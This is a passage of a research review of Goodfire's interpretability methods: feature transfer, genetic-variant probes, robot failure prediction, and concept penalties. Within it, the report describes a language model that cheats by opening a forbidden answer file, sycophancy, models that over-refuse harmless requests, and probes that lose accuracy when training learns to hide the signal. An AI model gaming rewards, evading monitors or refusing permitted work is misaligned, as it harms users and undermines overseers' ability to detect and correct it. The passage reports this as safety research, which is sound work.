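To test whether this leaning causes the errors, the researchers randomly rotated each class's examples around their average. This keeps the size of the spread the same but removes its link to the rivals. Accuracy rose from 85.5% to 100% in the image model DINOv3 and became nearly perfect in the audio and language models. With one number fitted per model, a formula based on this geometry predicted the accuracy of individual classes with correlations around 0.95 in the two models they examined most.

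That is good evidence of a common pattern, but Avidan and colleagues analysed each model separately and did not transfer features between them. The pattern could arise because similar things are hard to tell apart in any kind of data. The alternatives that compete with "leopard" in an image model and those that compete with a given word in a text model can follow the same law without the two models sharing any directions.

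Results on model size mildly support the hypothesis. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model, the share of the total spread that lies towards a class's hardest rival fell from 0.172 to 0.120. In the Qwen3 text models it fell from 0.241 to 0.175. Larger models in both families therefore separate classes better in the same way, but this doesn't show that the models are becoming more similar to each other.

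Several results above count against the strong version of the hypothesis. Much was lost in translating between two Gemma models trained on the same data. DINOv2 has concepts that two other image models lack. CLIP was trained explicitly to match pictures with captions, yet its image and text directions for the same concept can still be 55 degrees apart. Image patches came to resemble text late in Gemma and never in Llama-3.1-8B, though differences between the two models' SAEs could explain part of this contrast.

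The hypothesis describes a trend, and most of these tests used small or old models, so it could still hold for larger, newer ones. But a company that sells tools for today's models needs the features to match now. The hypothesis also gives the least help with genomic models, where a toolkit would need it most, because very little English text describes what a particular stretch of DNA does, whereas sentences often describe the same objects that photographs show.

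### What a shared concept would mean without language

InceptionV1 and Evo 2 contain no language model and did not learn from captions, so a text SAE has no text features to find in them. It may still run without an error if the activations are the right size. Llama-3.1-8B and the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2 both have 4,096 numbers per position, so a Llama SAE would run on Evo 2's activations and return a list of active features, but their English labels would have no connection to the DNA.

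InceptionV1 is the easier of the two because it takes images. A researcher could run it on the same photographs as CLIP and count features that respond together, or add InceptionV1 to a joint dictionary. Its middle layers have a 14 × 14 grid of positions, as does an image transformer that cuts a 224-pixel image into 16-pixel patches, so the positions would roughly line up. The classifier in the study by Thasarathan and colleagues is a fairly close stand-in for InceptionV1 because both learned from category labels. To connect InceptionV1 to Llama, a researcher would need to use captions, as Lee and colleagues did.

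Comparing features in Evo 2 and a text model first requires a definition of "the same concept". The most natural definition uses pairs of a gene's DNA and an English description of what the gene does. Suppose that, across 1,000 such pairs, a Llama feature for proteins that sit in cell membranes is active on 200 of the descriptions, an Evo 2 feature is active on 250 of the DNA sequences, and both are active on 150 pairs. About 50 pairs would overlap by chance, and the correlation between the two features is 0.58, so they are a reasonable candidate for a shared concept.

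If most of the membrane genes in the sample came from one group of bacteria, the Evo 2 feature might instead be detecting that group's typical DNA letter frequencies, and the Llama feature might be reacting to the group's name in the descriptions. Comparing genes within a single species would help rule this out. The definition also covers only concepts that people have already written about, so it excludes shared features for undiscovered biology.

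A full translation from Llama to Evo 2 would be even harder, because each of Evo 2's 4,096 numbers would depend on 4,096 weights and a constant. With only 4,000 described genes, a translation could fit the training pairs perfectly even if the descriptions were shuffled, so only its score on genes left out of training would be meaningful. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem because they could use any text to produce as many pairs as they wanted.

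None of the eight studies transfers features to or from a DNA model, InceptionV1 or a robot model. They therefore don't test whether a text SAE works on the language part of a VLA, whether one robot policy's features carry over to another, or whether there is any link between text and DNA features, though other groups may have tested some of these. For biologists, the most useful missing test might be a joint dictionary for Evo 2 and Nucleotide Transformer, which can read the same genome. The dictionary would only have to account for Evo 2 having a position for every letter and Nucleotide Transformer having one for every six. An unnamed feature that appeared in both models would be a better candidate for a laboratory experiment than one that appeared in Evo 2 alone, unless both had learned it from the same contaminated database.

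## Results reported outside ordinary language tasks, and how well they have been checked

Features learned from a language model rarely carry over unchanged to a model of DNA or robot movement, so a customer who works with such models is paying mainly for methods. The customer can judge those methods by their results outside ordinary text. Goodfire has published several such results, as have a few other groups, but some are much easier for outsiders to check than others.

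### Blood tests and genetic variants

Goodfire's best-known scientific claim is that an Alzheimer's model it studied with Prima Mente relies mostly on the lengths of DNA fragments in blood. Goodfire calls this the first major discovery in natural science to come from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The announcement gives no accuracy figure and doesn't compare the result with existing blood tests. Researchers had already used fragment lengths to detect cancer, so the claimed novelty is in applying them to Alzheimer's.

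The result on fragment lengths in blood is easier for outsiders to check than most in the field, because the team turned it into a simple classifier. Another laboratory could measure fragment lengths in its own patients' blood without Goodfire's tools or Prima Mente's model. The team tested the classifier on a separate group of patients, but both partners benefit if it works. Goodfire's precedent is a paper co-written by its chief scientist, Tom McGrath, on extracting new chess concepts from DeepMind's program AlphaZero and teaching them to a grandmaster. A grandmaster can try out a new concept within a few games, while doctors may need years to confirm a marker for a slowly developing disease.

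There are many more reported numbers for the Evo Variant Effect Explorer (EVEE). A variant is a place where someone's DNA differs from the reference genome. The public database ClinVar collects variants and laboratories' assessments of their effects, but about 2 million of its 4.2 million entries are labeled "uncertain significance". Goodfire's *Explaining 4.2 million genetic variants with state-of-the-art, interpretable predictions* describes a probe that uses the difference between Evo 2's activations for the normal sequence and for the sequence with the variant to predict whether the variant causes disease, without changing Evo 2's weights.

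Probes that combine many positions into one input usually average them, which loses information about which features occur together. Suppose there are two positions, and each of two features is active at strength 1 at one of them. The averages are 0.5 and 0.5 whether or not the features share a position. Goodfire's probe uses the covariance, the average product of the two features minus the product of their averages. This is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25 if they share a position and 0 − 0.25 = −0.25 if they don't. The probe can therefore distinguish a short pattern inside a particular structure from the same pattern outside it.

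On 839,000 single-letter variants from ClinVar, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.997, meaning it ranked a harmful variant above a harmless one in 99.7% of pairs. It scored 0.991 on short insertions and deletions, which weren't in its training data. Goodfire reports the probe beat several kinds of existing tool, including protein-based models.

A high overall AUROC can come partly from easy cases. Suppose 80% of harmful variants cut a protein short and 20% swap one amino acid for another, while 80% of harmless variants leave the protein unchanged and 20% swap an amino acid. A rule that used only the type of variant would reach an AUROC of 0.98 without being able to tell a harmful swap from a harmless one. Comparisons within each type are therefore more informative. Goodfire reports that its probe also outperformed the other methods within types, but its post gives no figures for those comparisons.

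ClinVar's labels are another concern, because laboratories may have used older prediction tools when assigning them. Goodfire avoided this problem by also testing the probe on four genes (BRCA1, BRCA2, TP53 and LDLR) for which researchers had made many variants in the laboratory and measured their effects directly. Goodfire says the probe "transfers" to these genes, but its post gives no scores.

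EVEE also tries to explain each variant. Goodfire trained more probes to detect known annotations, such as splice sites and regulatory elements, and recorded how much each variant shifted their predictions. A language model then wrote an explanation from these shifts, the disease prediction, and facts about the gene. A language model also graded the explanations for 154 well-studied variants, giving them 3.8 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for explanations written from basic information about the variant alone. The gap suggests that the probes add useful information. But well-studied variants are the ones that least need explaining, and a geneticist might grade differently. Goodfire says experts should treat the explanations as hypotheses, and that probes trained on known annotations would miss truly new mechanisms.

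EVEE came from Goodfire's collaboration with the Mayo Clinic. When Goodfire announced the partnership, it described goals, such as finding new biomarkers, rather than results. Mayo's doctors can supply medical knowledge that Goodfire lacks, but their involvement isn't an independent check because Mayo has a financial interest in the technology, which Goodfire disclosed in the announcement. The EVEE research was still in peer review when Goodfire published its post, and the company called laboratory experiments the necessary next step.

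### Diagnosing and predicting robot failures

Goodfire diagnosed an unstable robot for an unnamed team, but this example is the hardest to assess because the company gives no figures. A convincing account would include the robot's success rate before and after a repair, and a comparison with simpler checks, such as looking for unusual camera images.

Grant and colleagues trace π0.5's failures mainly to "coordinate-cluster brittleness", a dependence on objects being in familiar positions. Their tests included moving the objects, which an engineer can do without any interpretability tools. However, their linear probes recovered task-relevant information from every robot architecture they tested, which gives some support for a portable method.

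Probes may also help predict failures. Yang and Mokalla, in *Interpretable Signals Reveal Failure-Relevant Representations in Vision-Language-Action Models*, recorded activations and attention weights from π0.5's action expert in the LIBERO simulator. They trained probes to detect the direction of the robot's movement and the state of its gripper, then used the probes' confidence to predict whether a rollout would fail. The movement probe was the strongest predictor. Summaries of how the expert's attention was spread over the camera images also helped, while the gripper probes were weaker.

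Yang and Mokalla compared this with two baselines. The first measured how far a rollout's activations were from the average for successful rollouts, which requires no movement labels. The second used probes trained on random labels, which would also lose confidence if the original probes were losing it only because the activations were unusual. They found that meaningful movement labels were important for the signal.

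Their signals summarise a whole episode, which can include moments after the robot has already dropped something, but an operator needs an alarm in time to stop the robot. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) studies this harder problem of timely alarms on π0.5, GR00T and a real robot, and also tries to identify the kind of failure at the first alarm. On tasks seen in training, its full method, which combines the probe with CLIP, identified the kind of failure correctly 41.0% of the time with one guess and 76.0% with three. On unseen tasks, it did so 27.2% and 65.9% of the time. For the real robot, the one-guess figure on unseen cases was 61.5%, plus or minus 44 percentage points, so it is almost uninformative.

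### The language-model results that help sell the toolkit

Goodfire says that it halved a language model's hallucinations with interpretability-based training, and its home page gives the reduction as 58%. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop*, researchers trained a probe to detect hallucinations, then used it to steer the model while it ran and as a source of reward during further training. Showing how much the training contributed would require separate results for each use.

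How Goodfire counts hallucinations also matters. Suppose a model makes 100 factual claims, 20 of them false, and after training makes 50 claims, 10 of them false. The number of hallucinations has halved, but each claim is just as likely to be wrong as before. Goodfire's funding announcement doesn't specify whether it measured the number of false claims or the rate.

Monitoring is a simpler use of probes because it doesn't change the model. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when models cheat to get a higher score, and presents probes that can detect it in real time. Booth's TIME article *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* reports that Anthropic already uses probes to flag possible problems before an answer reaches the user. Probes take so little computation that a developer can run one on every answer.

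### One penalty for images and text

The most direct test of one method on two modalities comes from Goodfire itself. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) describe two ways to use internal signals during training, though press coverage makes them sound like a single technique. The first penalizes the model for basing its answer on an unwanted concept, and they tried it on both image and language models. The second lowers a model's reward when its output or activations contain the concept, and they tried it only on language models.

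The penalty needs a direction v for the unwanted concept, which Fel and colleagues usually get from a difference of averages. One version is

loss = task loss + λ × average of ν²

ν = (how fast the output changes along v) × (strength of the activation along v)

For example, if the activation is (2, 1) and the unwanted direction is (0, 1), the output might be 1 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 5. The output changes at a rate of 3 along the unwanted direction, and the activation has strength 1 there, so ν = 3 and the penalty is 9λ. Training can remove the penalty by reducing the weight of 3 to 0, so that the output no longer depends on the concept, or by reducing the strength of 1 to 0, so that the layer no longer encodes the concept and a probe there can't detect it.

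The first test used 2,066 pictures of birds. Every water bird appeared on a water background and every land bird on land, so a model could learn the labels from the backgrounds alone. The researchers estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds. They measured accuracy on whichever of the four combinations of bird and background had the lowest accuracy. DINOv2 got 51.6% with ordinary training and between 93% and 97.7% with the penalty on its last layer.

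The chest X-ray task was to detect a collapsed lung. Doctors usually treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on the image, so a classifier can learn to look for the tube instead. Fel and colleagues used 1,152 training images in which the drain was present exactly when the lung had collapsed. They trained a linear classifier on the activations of RAD-DINO, an image model for X-rays. For the worst combination of lung condition and drain presence, the classifier was right 33.3% of the time, compared with 56.0% when they trained it on balanced images. When they used drain labels to find the direction, the penalty closed most of that gap.

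The test set had only 100 patients, 25 for each combination. If the true accuracy is 56%, the standard error with 25 patients is √(0.56 × 0.44 / 25), or about 10 percentage points, so small differences between methods are weak evidence that one is better. The experiment shows that the penalty can reduce reliance on a known shortcut in medical images, but even the balanced classifier is far from being useful in a hospital.

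The same penalty reduced sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users too readily, in language models. Fel and colleagues measured it by asking a factual question, objecting to the model's answer, and counting how often the model changed it. The open language model OLMo 3 becomes much more sycophantic during a training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Yet a language model acting as judge found signs of sycophancy in less than 1% of the pairs, more often in the rejected answers. The likely cause is that most preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model that is far less sycophantic, so training passed on the difference.

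Removing 30,000 suspicious pairs lowered sycophancy only slightly, so deleting bad examples alone would not have solved the problem. With the penalty, sycophancy stayed at about the level it had before this stage, and the model kept the improvements in its other abilities. The method also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters.

The penalty worked on both images and text, but the best version of it differed. At a middle layer of DINOv2, the most accurate version, at 93.8%, swapped in the background strength from another picture and measured the change in the output. The version in the formula above was the least accurate, at 85.9%. For sycophancy, the version in the formula worked best and the swapping version failed. An engineer who chose a version using bird pictures and then tried it on OLMo 3 might have concluded that the method doesn't work on language models.

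With DINOv2 frozen, the choice of direction also affected accuracy on the worst group, which was about 90% with directions from a difference of averages and about 80% with directions from an ordinary probe trained on the same balanced images. A probe is trained to separate the two groups as accurately as possible, so it can put weight on activations that help cancel out noise. The penalty requires the direction in which activations change with the background, which may differ from the probe's direction.

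### What happens to a probe when it becomes a reward

A known problem with the reward method is that training can change the signal as well as the behaviour. Fel and colleagues tested the method on arithmetic puzzles with Qwen3.5-9B, a language model with 9 billion parameters. The model had to work out a target number, and the answer was in a file it had been told not to open. A correct solution on attempt n earned 0.8 + 0.2/n. The researchers then compared each rollout's probe score with those of the other 31 in its group and subtracted up to 0.4 for each standard deviation above the average.

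A rollout that opens the file and succeeds at once earns 1. If its probe score is two standard deviations above the average, it loses 0.8 at full strength and ends up with 0.2. A rollout that takes four honest attempts earns 0.85. If its probe score is half a standard deviation below the average, it gains 0.2 and ends up with 1.05, so training now favours the honest rollout.

With ordinary training, the model went from opening the file in about 15% of rollouts to opening it every time within ten updates. With the probe in the reward, it almost stopped opening the file and solved 96–98% of puzzles without it. Using a random direction instead of the probe didn't help. Removing the cheating rollouts from the training data worked in only one of three runs.

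In the arithmetic puzzles, the prompt gave a range for the target number, and the target was always the lowest number in that range. A model that learned this pattern could get full marks without opening the answer file, and the researchers would count its solutions as honest. The chess test is better evidence because the pattern doesn't help there. After training only on the arithmetic puzzles, the ordinarily trained model opened a forbidden answer file in 99% of chess puzzles, up from 30% before training. The models trained with an internal signal opened it in at most 0.4% and solved 48–71% of the puzzles without it.

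The original probe's accuracy at detecting cheating fell from 98% to 57%, close to guessing, when the training algorithm could adjust the model's activations directly to lower the probe's score. Accuracy stayed at 87–90% when the score affected only the reward. A newly trained probe reached 97–98% in every case, so the information was still there, but in a slightly different form. An operator who kept using the old probe would have missed much of the cheating and couldn't have detected the problem from the probe's output alone.

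Fel and colleagues repeatedly removed an unwanted concept's direction from a small network, continuing to train it after each removal. When they did this often, the network learned to store the concept in products of features, which a linear probe couldn't detect but a more flexible one could. They observed something similar in DINOv2 with an existing method for erasing concepts. A monitoring tool for models trained this way would therefore need more than one kind of probe.

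The method can also suppress too much. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded Mistral-7B, a language model, only for avoiding a "harmfulness" direction measured in a frozen copy of itself, with a separate term to keep it close to its usual behaviour. On one test, harmfulness fell from 0.70 to 0.01, compared with 0.16 for an earlier method that trains through a probe. But the two models tested refused 14–20% of harmless requests, compared with 2–10% under the earlier method. After much longer training, Mistral-7B wrote long moralising passages or repeated refusals, which still received low harmfulness scores. These results come from one run per setting.

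Goodfire's researchers ran these experiments, and the paper links to code for repeating them. Booth reports that the largest models tested are roughly 1/300th the size of leading systems. TIME's article also quotes Naomi Saphra of Boston University, who thinks the method could be a breakthrough, depending partly on whether the improvements justify the human effort of finding and interpreting the internal patterns. The paper thanks Saphra for reading a draft, so her comment is informed, but it isn't a replication. The article discloses that TIME's owner is the chief executive of Salesforce, a Goodfire investor.

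### Probes compared with sparse autoencoders

Most of the results above come from probes or differences of averages, although Goodfire first became known for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The simpler tools also often do better than SAEs in direct comparisons. They did so in the evaluation on 113 text tasks and, by a small margin, in *LAMBDA*'s prophage test, where only the classifier had used labels.

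Some studies reached the opposite conclusion. Lamsiyah and colleagues, who reviewed 138 studies of SAEs, attribute part of the disagreement to weak baselines. Gallifant and colleagues found that SAE classifiers did well on Gemma, but compared them only with classifiers that used the activation at the last word piece. In 2025, Kantamneni and colleagues added a stronger baseline, a classifier on raw activations that learns which positions to attend to. This reduced the advantage of SAE classifiers that combine positions.

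Suppose a message of 100 word pieces contains a phone number at positions 40 to 45, and the task is to detect private data. A classifier that uses only position 100 may find little trace of the number. An SAE classifier that takes each feature's highest strength across the message can detect it at position 42, but so can a plain probe that runs at every position and keeps the highest score. In that case the improvement comes from looking at every position, not from the SAE.

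Lamsiyah and colleagues warn that this doesn't explain every disagreement, since both studies tried combining positions. They also describe a benchmark in which researchers steered a language model to answer in a chosen language. A difference of averages scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two tests used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. They recommend comparing an SAE with a supervised probe that has the same information, and add that SAE features can still be useful for exploring data when nobody has yet decided what to look for.

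If the portable part of the toolkit is the probe, its portability depends on labels. The code for a probe is nearly the same for all the models in this table, but the labels come from very different places:

| What the researchers detected | Tool | Source of the labels | Who ran the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease, from blood | Simple classifier on fragment lengths | Patients' diagnoses | Goodfire and Prima Mente |
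| Harmful genetic variants | Probe on Evo 2 | ClinVar | Goodfire, with the Mayo Clinic |
| Failing robot rollouts | Probes on π0.5 | Movements and outcomes in a simulator | Yang and Mokalla |
| Chest drains in X-rays | Difference of averages in RAD-DINO | 600 images balanced by drain and disease | Fel and colleagues |
| Cheating on puzzles | Probe on Qwen3.5-9B | The model's own permitted and forbidden file accesses | Fel and colleagues |
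| Harmful answers | Difference of averages in Mistral and Llama | Answers from BeaverTails, a collection of harmful and safe answers | Fel and colleagues |

Labels are easiest to get for language models, because a program can record which file a model opened, and a second language model can often judge an answer. A simulator can also record whether a robot succeeded, but on a real robot someone usually has to watch or build a sensor. EVEE's probe would be impossible without ClinVar, which took laboratories many years to assemble. A company that builds probes for all four kinds of model therefore depends on experts in some fields far more than in others, even when those experts never work on the project.

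So far, outside groups have mostly checked other Goodfire results. *LAMBDA* tested the prophage feature and inneratom-ai tested neuron sparsity, and each test confirmed part of the original result and narrowed what it means. This is a reason to be cautious about the exact figures for EVEE and the X-rays until other groups have tested them.

Fel and colleagues also tried to reduce the need for labels by using an SAE to suggest them. They trained one with 12,288 features on RAD-DINO and kept the 120 features that best separated images with a collapsed lung from images without one. They then asked the language model Claude Opus 5.5 to rate how likely each feature was to be a misleading clue, using one prompt about tubes and lines and a more general one about anything that wasn't evidence of a collapsed lung. With the general prompt, the model picked out 38 features, including ones for heart-monitor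 leads, printed text and the edges of the image as well as drains.

The researchers used these features to sort images into those that probably showed a misleading clue and those that didn't, then calculated the directions to penalise. The first direction was the difference between the two groups' averages. For the others, they paired images with and without a misleading clue and took the main directions in which the differences varied from pair to pair. With several directions instead of one, the penalty worked as well as or better than training on balanced images in several cases. The SAE was useful here because it found clues that nobody had labelled.

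But the 600 images they sorted were the same ones they had balanced for the labelled version, with 150 for each combination of drain and disease, and assembling such a set requires drain labels. A hospital where every X-ray of a collapsed lung also showed a drain would have no examples without one, and would probably need a radiologist to find some before the method could work.
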